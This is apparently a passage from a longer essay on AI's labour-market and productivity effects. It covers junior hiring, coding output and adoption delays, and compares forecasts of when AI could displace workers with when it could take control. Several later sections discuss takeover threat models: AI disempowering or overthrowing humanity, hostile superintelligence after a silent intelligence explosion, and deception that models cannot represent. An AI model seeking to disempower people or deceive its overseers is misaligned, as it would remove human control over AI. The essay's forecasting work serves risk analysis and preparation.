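AI has also created jobs. Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Partly as a result, factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 between January and October. These jobs may disappear when the building boom ends, and until then they could hide losses elsewhere. But apart from the boom, early figures may overstate the harm. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that new technology destroys jobs before it creates them, and uses earlier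 waves of automation to compare employment in existing and new firms.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign of displacement is among workers aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a payroll provider, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far language models could do or speed up their tasks.

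Employment of young workers in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three-fifths, it grew by about 10%. If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had grown as fast, it would have reached 110% of its 2022 level instead of 89%, which is 19% lower. The widely reported 19% is this gap between the two groups, and only about half of it comes from a fall in employment. The same gap was 15% in July 2025.

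Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%. The gap for young workers appeared mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not in those where AI helps people do their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing textbook knowledge than knowledge from experience, and that new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

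Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Working from home makes it harder to supervise and train beginners, and the jobs that people can do from home are largely those that AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI. Analysed separately, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the paper analysed both together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

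The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. Tucker (2026) of the US Census Bureau found in *You're (not) Hired* that hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped immediately in the industries and states most exposed to AI, and that their employment fell by 12% over ten quarters. But in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, only 3.7% of firms reported using AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. It is hard to see how so few firms could have caused an immediate drop.

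Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that their gap remains when they control for remote work. It also kept widening until mid-2026, years after the shift to working from home. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Both explanations may be right. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate, well-documented tasks, which made them easier to automate. Remote work could then account for most of the early decline and AI for a growing part of the later one. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025 and can't rule this out.

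In June 2026, 5.7% of recent graduates aged 22 to 27 were unemployed, compared with 4.1% of all workers, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But AI's spread has not visibly worsened graduates' unemployment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared June to August 2026 with the previous four summers, because graduates' unemployment always rises in summer. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate showed no significant increase in 2026 either.

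These results are compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts towards the gap but is not unemployed. This is displacement without durable unemployment, which is what Karnofsky expected from AI that can do only some jobs. The graduate may still lose a good deal of income.

### Output and productivity

US output per hour grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the Second World War. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports faster growth in the third quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6%, but single quarters vary a lot. Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The improvement began three years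 before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused all of it.

In November 2025, Deming and his colleagues Alexander Bick and Adam Blandin estimated that generative AI had raised American labour productivity by at most 1.3%, or about 0.4 percentage points a year, in the three years since ChatGPT's release. The estimate relies on workers' own reports of how much time AI saves them, and people who save an hour don't always use it to produce more. Even if AI's contribution has since tripled, it would be only about 1.3 points a year, whereas explosive growth means output growing by about 30% a year.

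Workers' share of US output has changed more noticeably, falling to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the past year, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation, about half as fast as productivity. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers' share falls as automation advances, even while wages rise. But the US share has been drifting down since about 2000, so the record low is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

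### More code, but not much more software

Programmers took up AI earlier than most workers, so their experience can show early what happens after adoption. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It used records of their work and their AI use to compare developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers who had not.

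The gains from AI coding tools shrink as the work gets closer to a finished product. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and autonomous agents to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan. For agents that work alongside the developer, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more requests to add code to a project and 20% more releases.

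Somebody has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and take responsibility for releasing it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of this human work. The standard formula with that elasticity shows how tight the limit can be. Suppose that

*releases = [0.57 × code⁻³ + 0.43 × human work⁻³]^(−1/3)*

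with everything starting at 1. The weights are hypothetical, chosen to match the study's result. When code rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, releases rise by 30%. With unlimited code, they would rise by only about 32%. So the developers would already have received nearly all the benefit that better coding alone can bring. But if they used the time they saved to do 50% more of the human work, releases would rise by 87%.

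Demand can be a bottleneck too. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps but no increase in total use. People have limited time to spend on apps, so some of the new ones may have drawn users away from older ones.

### Why firms are slow to use AI

The Census Bureau found that about 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. It changed the survey question in November 2025, so these figures aren't comparable with the 3.7% from 2023. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms will use AI in early 2031. Workers have adopted AI faster than firms, and nearly half already used it in the surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Neither figure measures how much work AI does, because a firm where one accountant occasionally consults a chatbot counts as a user.

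Cost is the simplest reason for delay, and probably the one that shrinks fastest for office work. The best AI systems already cost about as much as people do per acceptable freelance project, but a firm also has to pay to connect the system to its records and check that it works. Unlike a village solicitor, an insurer can spread that expense over thousands of claims.

Reliability takes longer. If an AI system gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 50-step job without error only about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 95%. Managers seem to take this into account. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra staff, and randomly varied the type of work. When the tasks required judgement, managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of a junior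 employee, and they considered human oversight more important. These are stated intentions and may change as AI improves, but the same managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of juniors.

Unreliability is better described as a missing ability than as a deployment delay. If a firm won't let an AI system handle complaints because the system sometimes invents refunds, the firm is waiting for a system that can do the job.

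The need to reorganise a business does delay automation, and telephone operators are the classic example. Inventors developed automatic switching around 1890. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, began to adopt it only in the late 1910s, automated about half its network between 1920 and 1940, and finished in the late 1970s. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that AT&T had built its system around operators, so it had to change much of the rest of its business before it could replace them. Automation was also profitable only in larger towns at first. Young women who would once have become operators found other work, but existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid jobs or out of work a decade later.

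Regulation protects some jobs directly. Roughly a fifth of American workers, including doctors, lawyers and electricians, hold an occupational licence. But a law that requires a doctor's signature doesn't set the number of doctors a hospital must employ. If AI prepared every diagnosis, one doctor might sign for work that used to take five. Licensing is therefore better at stopping AI from replacing a whole occupation than at preventing job losses within it.

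Liability can keep people at work even where the law allows AI to do everything. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Suppose AI saves a firm $20 per case but adds a 0.1% chance of a $50,000 mistake. Mistakes would then cost an average of $50 per case, so the firm would lose money by using AI. Insurance could spread this risk, but insurers need experience to set a price. Better AI would also solve the problem by making fewer mistakes.

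The need for physical equipment causes the longest delay in automating manual jobs. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024. Even if every robot went to the United States and replaced one worker, replacing half of American workers at that rate would take about 150 years. If production doubled every year, it would take a little over seven years. Today's industrial robots couldn't do most of those jobs, but the calculation shows that growth in robot production matters far more than its current level. Automating office work requires only data centres, which companies are already building at record speed.

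### Would an AI employee spread faster?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products and getting those products adopted. Electric motors, for example, took about 40 years to raise factory productivity much, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers can't rush risky applications such as driving, because they learn to make a system safe partly by using it in the real world, and can expand its use only as it becomes safe.

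Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite case in 2024. Today's AI takes a lot of work to fit into a business, but he expected AI that a firm could take on like a remote employee. It would use the same email, documents and video calls as everyone else, so the firm would not need to reorganise around it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further in December 2025 and called slow adoption an excuse for AI's lack of ability. He thought AI that really worked like a person would spread faster than firms can hire people, because it could read a company's files in minutes and the company could copy it once it had learned the job.

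Hiring is a better comparison than electrification for AI of this kind. Firms take on millions of strangers every month without redesigning their offices. An AI employee that could also review code and decide what to release would remove the bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for AI that does only part of a job, as most AI does today. The deployment delay therefore probably gets shorter as AI improves, as Christiano also expected. History may be a poor guide to how long the last part of the transition takes.

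But some of the delay would remain. An AI employee couldn't hold a licence under current law, and a firm couldn't discipline it or sue it for negligence. Each copy would make the same mistakes, which could turn one bad decision into thousands. A cautious firm might therefore test an AI employee for longer than it would test a person, although competition from less cautious firms would pressure it to hurry.

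### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional report from June 2028 that unsettled investors. In the story, AI agents become good enough to replace many office workers. Companies dismiss staff and spend the savings on more AI. The dismissed workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut staff too. American unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the stock market falls 38% from its peak. The story has mass displacement without explosive growth or a loss of human control, so it is a useful test of whether the labour market could collapse first.

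Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied that better AI doesn't automatically mean faster adoption, and that new technologies usually spread slowly at first. It also argued that replacing so many workers would require so much computing power that the price of computing would rise until employing people was cheaper again. It noted that job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier. Smith, who had argued that comparative advantage could protect wages, objected that the story had no explicit model of the economy.

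Another problem is that somebody has to buy what the machines produce. If output rises while wages fall, the extra income goes to the owners of companies and computing power, who can spend or invest it. Central banks can also cut interest rates, and governments can send people money. This makes a permanent slump from overproduction unlikely. But a severe recession is still possible, because income could shift from people who spend most of it to people who save most of it, and policymakers could respond too slowly. Even if spending recovered, the people who had lost their jobs might not find work.

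So far, events have not followed the scenario. It has AI layoffs beginning in early 2026, but Hindustan Times quotes economists at the consultancy EY-Parthenon describing layoffs in early December as "historically low". For unemployment to reach 10.2% by June 2028 with the same labour force, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 10.5 million in 19 months, or roughly 550,000 a month. That would be faster than in the recession after 2007, when the rate went from 5% to 10% in 22 months. The scenario's date now looks very unlikely, but the absence of the predicted layoffs is weaker evidence about whether the same sequence could happen later, with better AI.

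### How to tell a long delay from a high threshold

The small effects so far are consistent with the view that lasting unemployment begins only when AI can do everything that many workers can do, which is still far off. They are equally consistent with a long delay in deployment. The national unemployment rate can't distinguish between these explanations, because under both it would stay ordinary until the change begins.

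A better test would compare how many people new and old firms need to do the same work. A market research company founded in 2026 has no departments to reorganise and needs no licence and few machines, so most causes of delay don't apply to it. Suppose established companies employ 100 people for every 500 clients. If new companies can serve 500 similar clients equally well with ten people, including contractors, AI can already replace most of those workers and the old companies are slow to adopt it. If the new companies need 80, AI still lacks important abilities. Testing for durable unemployment would also require following the people who lose their jobs to these competitors to see whether they find other work at a wage they will accept.

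The closest evidence suggests that missing abilities explain a good deal of AI's limited effect so far. The developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied had already adopted AI, yet they released only 30% more software, though some may have worked under review rules that their employers wrote before AI agents existed. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve no such rules, licences or established departments, and the best AI system still fails on more than half of them. But if the failure rate keeps falling as fast as it did over the past year, slow adoption could soon become the main reason why remote workers still have jobs.

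## How much time would separate the thresholds?

If most people stay in work because AI still lacks some abilities, the time between the thresholds depends on how quickly AI acquires them. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson used a model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

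Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He counts a task as automatable only if firms could profitably adapt their work to AI within a year and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. His starting point of a fifth is fairly arbitrary, but he thought 5% might reflect a single success such as driving, and that at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so AI that could do a fifth of their work could add roughly $10 trillion. By the end point, he thinks AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

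The model measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. For the largest training run at any time:

*effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent*

Davidson's best guess is that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to learn all cognitive tasks as to learn a fifth of them. The time to cross this gap is

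*years = log(size of the gap) ÷ log(growth factor per year)*

Crossing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute takes four years if effective compute grows tenfold each year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold each year.

The size of the gap matters just as much, and Davidson thought anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold was plausible. If training compute grew tenfold a year, crossing the gap would take between one and eight years. One argument for a small gap is that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and tripling the size of an AI model normally takes about ten times as much training compute. If chimpanzees could never do a fifth of our cognitive tasks, a tenfold increase might be enough to take AI from a fifth of those tasks to all of them. An argument for a large gap is that AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others. Language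 models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with 10,000 times less compute than others, and the tasks in a whole economy vary more than benchmarks do.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, crossing the gap between the thresholds takes about 12 years with human investment alone. Automated research shortens this to about five. AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks can also help design algorithms and chips. Davidson guessed that AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast if AI did a fifth of the researchers' tasks, and 1.8 times as fast if it did two-fifths. Faster research produces models that can do more tasks, including more research tasks. AI also raises output, which pays for larger training runs. On average, effective compute then grows about sixfold a year instead of twofold.

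Davidson also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median fell to about three years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work and so be automated earlier. His own median estimate was also three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. His median is five years if the count starts when AI can do a fifth of the tasks in AI research and chip research.

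Some of these inputs are out of date. In 2023, Davidson took the small size of the AI market as a sign that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The best model now completes 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The index covers only some remote work, but 1% looks far too low. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is also a larger speed-up than Davidson expected at the one-fifth mark.

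The model's median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, and many forecasters now expect it much sooner. In the model, the earlier such AI arrives, the shorter the crossing. If training it took 100,000 times less compute than Davidson's median guess, his estimated chance of a crossing in under three years would rise from about 50% to 70%. Erdil and Barnett argue that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and that one can't easily replace the other. If they are right, the crossing would take longer than the model estimates.

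### Work with the hands, and work nobody has handed over

The model leaves out physical work. The full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, counts the thinking part of a manual job as a cognitive task. For a plumber, that includes looking at the leak, listening to the pipes and deciding from second to second what to do, but not turning the wrench. AI could therefore reach the end point while plumbers and carers still had work, if robots were too clumsy or expensive to use. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much work this could involve. Of 18,786 tasks in the O\*NET survey of American occupations, 37.4% had an estimated automation potential below 10%, a bar low enough that many tasks only partly based on text passed it.

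The three years are best read as the time between AI that could displace many office workers and AI that could take control. They are little guide to when people run out of work altogether. Growth could also lag behind. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology stay as they are. That is enough for about five years of growth at 30%, and output can rise further with better technology and more factories.

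Davidson also distinguishes what AI could do from what people use it for. If AI stays under human control, he expects its use to take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to over 95%, because of the usual deployment delays, opposition from workers and caution about handing over decisions. Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and firms immediately start using it for 20% of their work. On Davidson's medians, AI could do all cognitive tasks by 2033, but firms wouldn't use it for nearly all their work until about 2040. For most of the seven years in between, AI that could take over would exist while many people still did work it could do.

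Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity, which puts the existential-risk threshold late in the automation of cognitive work. But he still gave a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to world output when it became capable of this, the equivalent of only about 6% of cognitive tasks. That would be close to Kokotajlo's forecast of danger before much economic change, although Davidson called the 15% especially uncertain. His model can't predict when AI becomes dangerous, because it doesn't represent abilities such as deception.

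### Could half of humanity be unemployable for years before AI could take over?

Ord's three markers for transformative AI started a dispute about the same gap in the comments on *Broad Timelines*. One reader found it plausible that AI would make half of people permanently unemployable, and double the rate of technological progress, years before it could take over from humanity. A commenter called Kaarel answered that this combination was unlikely to last, for two reasons:

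1. If more than half of people are unemployable and progress has doubled, a huge number of AI systems will probably be doing AI research very well, unless strong regulation stops them. They would think up new algorithms more than 100 times as fast as people do now.
2. Ten years of thinking by the human AI research community, followed by a training run of at most a month, would be enough to get from AI at the level of the best people to vastly superhuman AI. Kaarel guessed that even one year of thinking would do.

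At 100 times the speed, ten years of thinking takes about five weeks. If training takes another month, vastly superhuman AI would follow in a little over two months.

The first reader replied by asking why anyone would still be employable. If employers have no use for 60% of people but still want the other 40%, there must be something AI can't do. Robots might just be bad at some jobs, but the reader thought it more likely that AI also couldn't yet think as well as people in every respect. In that case, it might not speed up research a hundredfold. AI could then do most paid work with little supervision but still think less well than people in some respects for at least a few years.

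Kaarel wondered whether the reader was really picturing the automation of half of today's jobs, rather than half of people being useless to every employer. Automation on the first scale has probably happened several times in history, but the second would be new. The reader had meant the second, but became less certain and revised the original comment.

Kaarel is right that it would take extremely capable AI to make half of people unemployable. Another commenter pointed out that about a quarter of the world's workers were in farming in 2019, mostly on small farms that AI may affect only indirectly. If they all kept their work, two-thirds of other workers would have to become unemployable to reach half of the total. By then, AI companies, which adopt AI faster than almost anyone else, would have had years to use the same technology on their own research.

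Whether this supports a hundredfold speed-up depends on who is still employable. If they are mostly carers whose patients want a human, or judges whose jobs the law protects, their employment isn't evidence that AI is bad at research. If they are mostly scientists who decide which experiments are worth running, the first reader is right. Ord told 80,000 Hours that even instantaneous programming might not change timelines much, because AI would also have to help with these harder parts of research.

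The second premise is weaker, because thinking 100 times as fast doesn't produce 100 times as many chips for experiments. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose thinking and experiments are equally important, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them:

*speed of research = [½ × thinking^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × experiments^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

If thinking rises to 100 and experiments stay at 1, the results are:

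| How well thinking replaces experiments | Speed of research | Time for ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 2 times | 5 years |
| Elasticity of 0.7 | 3.7 times | 2.7 years |
| Elasticity of 1 | 10 times | 1 year |
| Experiments aren't needed | 100 times | 5 weeks |

The equal weights are hypothetical and the true elasticity is unknown. But with an elasticity of 0.7, which Erdil and Barnett used, Kaarel's two months would become almost three years, about as long as the first reader thought an uneven AI could last.

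Another commenter raised a similar objection, expecting AI researchers to use up the easier ideas and then have to wait for better chips. Kaarel replied by citing an estimate by the researcher Steven Byrnes that the cost of training a small language model had fallen 600-fold in seven years, with better hardware explaining only a factor of six. The remaining factor of 100 came from improvements such as better algorithms. At the same rate, such improvements would cut the cost about 700-fold in ten years. Kaarel added that this does not count entirely new ways of learning, which could matter more, but accepted that the estimate should come down somewhat because the people who made those improvements had seven years of experiments to learn from.

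Davidson's own guess is between the two sides. He expected AI to take less than a year to go from matching professionals at all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them, because AI would increase the effort going into better algorithms more than tenfold. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, he similarly guessed that less than a year after AI matches expert researchers at AI research, it could improve enough to overthrow humanity easily.

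Forecasters have been more cautious about much smaller speed-ups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress in the next few years would fit the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. Estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on projects that take a month. None of these scenarios included half of people already being unemployable, so the estimates don't directly contradict Kaarel, but they suggest that most forecasters would find a hundredfold speed-up surprising.

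AI researchers disagree about this too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies.

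### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

The largest surveys of AI researchers seem to imply a gap of decades. AI Impacts, a research group, asks about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. These are the years by which researchers gave each milestone a 50% chance:

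| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In the first survey, in 2016, the date for every task was 2061. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the latest results come from 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024, though AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. About one in ten invited researchers responded, and those at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

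An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The survey's forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than its date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. The survey team doesn't know why the difference is so large and suggests that definitions and wording explain part of it.

One possible reason is that different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to notice the conflict. Another is that a question about occupations may bring to mind the whole job of a surgeon or schoolteacher, including its trust and responsibility, while "every task" may sound like a list of separate exercises. Some researchers may also have estimated when society would let machines do the job, although both questions were only about what machines could do.

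The statistical method could also affect the dates. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each set of answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. If a researcher gives full automation a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 50, the analyst has to estimate the date for 50% from a fitted curve, and different curves can give dates decades apart.

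The gap is much narrower for early dates. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027, and the same chance that they could do every occupation by 2037. That is a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% mark.

Both dates refer to capability, so the 56 years between them are not the time between AI that can replace everyone and AI that actually does. Both milestones also include physical work and a condition about price, which puts them close to the threshold for making everyone unemployable and well beyond Davidson's end point. AI Impacts also asked how likely an existential catastrophe is, but not when it would happen, so these surveys can't show whether the danger comes before or after the last jobs go. The median researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% in 2023.

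### Forecasts of AI and of its effects

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts several levels of AI separately. In an essay for Forethought, Ord reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. For superintelligence, a far higher level, a commenter on the essay gives 80% intervals of 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for his colleague Eli Lifland. The two levels could arrive in the same year in the fastest futures Kokotajlo considers, and more than a century apart in the slowest. Kaarel's first premise is demanding by the project's standards, because its hundredfold speedup is well past the 25-fold speedup in AI research that defines the project's "superhuman AI researcher", though short of the 250-fold speedup of its "superintelligent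 AI researcher".

These dates are about capability. Subtracting one median from another doesn't necessarily give the gap between two levels. For example, there might be three equally likely futures. In the first, expert-level AI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2050. In the second, they arrive in 2040 and 2041, and in the third, in 2050 and 2051. The medians are 2040 and 2050, ten years apart, but the gap is one year in two of the three futures.

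*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's long-running panel predicted that AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be a large effect, but it sounds smaller than a second Industrial Revolution.

A study by the institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters about both employment and growth. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, the economists on average gave a 47% chance of "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI can run a research laboratory with some human help and complete complex projects under supervision. They gave a 14% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI can do years of research in days and act as independently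 as a chief executive.

If AI progresses rapidly, economists in the study expect the share of American adults who work or seek work to fall from 61.9% to 59.3% by 2030. About 4% of today's labour force would have left, a serious loss but far from mass unemployability. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the fastest scenarios could also raise economic growth to levels not seen since the Second World War.

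AI that does two years of research in a week works about 100 times as fast as people. Kaarel expects that speed only once half of people are unemployable, while the economists expect that nearly everyone who works today would still be working. The economists could be right if firms take several years to use such AI, or if it can't do physical work. If they are, and Kaarel's second premise is also right, AI could become vastly superhuman while most people still had jobs. But the economists may have paid more attention to how fast employment usually changes than to what such AI could do, and few of them consider a scenario with AI this fast likely.

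Part of the wider disagreement is about AI's future abilities. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out at Anthropic, compared the company's staff with US adults. More than half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers think so about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. An Anthropic employee and a shop manager who made the same forecast about their own jobs would therefore tend to expect similar unemployment.

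The same survey suggests that many people expect AI to make scientific breakthroughs before it can do their jobs. Only 5% of US workers think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030, while 39% of US adults think it will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. This resembles Karnofsky's order, but making a single discovery is much easier than automating science. AI could make one even if it succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, whereas a job such as payroll requires accurate results every month.

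## What difference does the order make to warning and preparation?

The order of the thresholds affects what the world will be like when the most dangerous AI systems arrive, and preparations that suit one world may be useless in another. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* sets out three possible paths that differ in what AI changes first.

### Three paths

On the first path, a "silent" intelligence explosion, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly. Governments and companies, still working much as they do today, suddenly face superintelligent and possibly hostile AI. Preparing to automate safety research would be most useful, since people would have too little time to do it all themselves. Plans for a coordinated slowdown might also buy some time. Most other problems could wait until superintelligent AI can help solve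 them.

On the second path, AI transforms the economy before the intelligence explosion. Many people lose their jobs, and research speeds up but still needs humans. By the time the explosion came, people would have learned through trial and error how to handle AI agents. Different groups might hold power, and governments might be struggling to keep up with industry. Useful preparations would include laws for AI agents of roughly human ability and contingency plans in case governments stopped acting in their citizens' interest. Plans that need strong political will would become more realistic.

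On the third path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. For example, two rival governments might negotiate using forecasts from an AI system they both trust. Leaders would understand their situation better than anyone can today, and large international agreements might become feasible. It would make sense to lay the groundwork for such agreements now, and to find ways to measure which AI tools deserve trust, because these tools could also mislead millions of people.

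Forethought doubts the silent path for three reasons. Today's AI already seems close to being able to cause important changes. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems weaker than AGI should be able to change a lot. People can also adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. Three years after ChatGPT came out, about a billion people were using chatbots every week.

There is still a case for planning around the silent path. Progress towards AGI might be too fast for other technologies to spread first. Preparation might also do an unusual amount of good on this path, because the stakes would be extreme, few other people would be working on the problem, and the world would still be familiar enough to plan for. If the silent path has a 20% chance, but an hour of work does five times as much good there as on the other paths, an hour spent preparing for it has an expected value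 of 0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for an hour spent on the others.

Forethought replies that the proposed preparations for the silent path often seem underwhelming, and that people today may have more influence over early changes. Later researchers can work on later problems with AI's help, but only people alive before the first big change can prepare for it. The point about neglect has also weakened since 2025, because AI safety is now a major political issue.

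### Would mass unemployment serve as a warning?

If displacement came first, voters would see AI's power in their own lives and might demand limits on it before it became dangerous. This would require enough time between the job losses and the danger to pass a law. On Davidson's median estimate, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. If firms take the first 18 months to dismiss enough people for unemployment to rise clearly, and politicians then take a year to pass a law, they pass it only six months before AI can do all cognitive tasks. Politicians might well take longer, as Amodei describes political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

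The warning could also be hard to recognise. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Politicians could blame the recession for these losses and wait for a recovery.

Even if everyone blamed AI for unemployment, they might ask for money rather than safety. The AI Frontiers article, for example, covers policies for the near, medium and long term, and mentions AI's extreme risks only in a proviso that people manage to avoid them. That focus is reasonable in an article about work, but a government facing mass unemployment might have the same priorities.

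A government dealing with mass job losses would probably be shorter of political attention than of money for AI safety work. If another 5% of the American labour force lost their jobs and each person received $20,000 a year, the cost would be about $170 billion a year. Employing a thousand safety evaluators at $500,000 each would add only 0.3% to that. Income support could also make a government reluctant to slow AI if it paid for the benefits by taxing AI companies, because holding those companies back would reduce its revenue.

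### Public opinion before mass unemployment

Americans already worry about both job losses and extinction from AI, even though unemployment is only about 4%. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Majorities in both parties thought the risk to jobs was high. The parties differed more on extinction, which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans considered a high risk.

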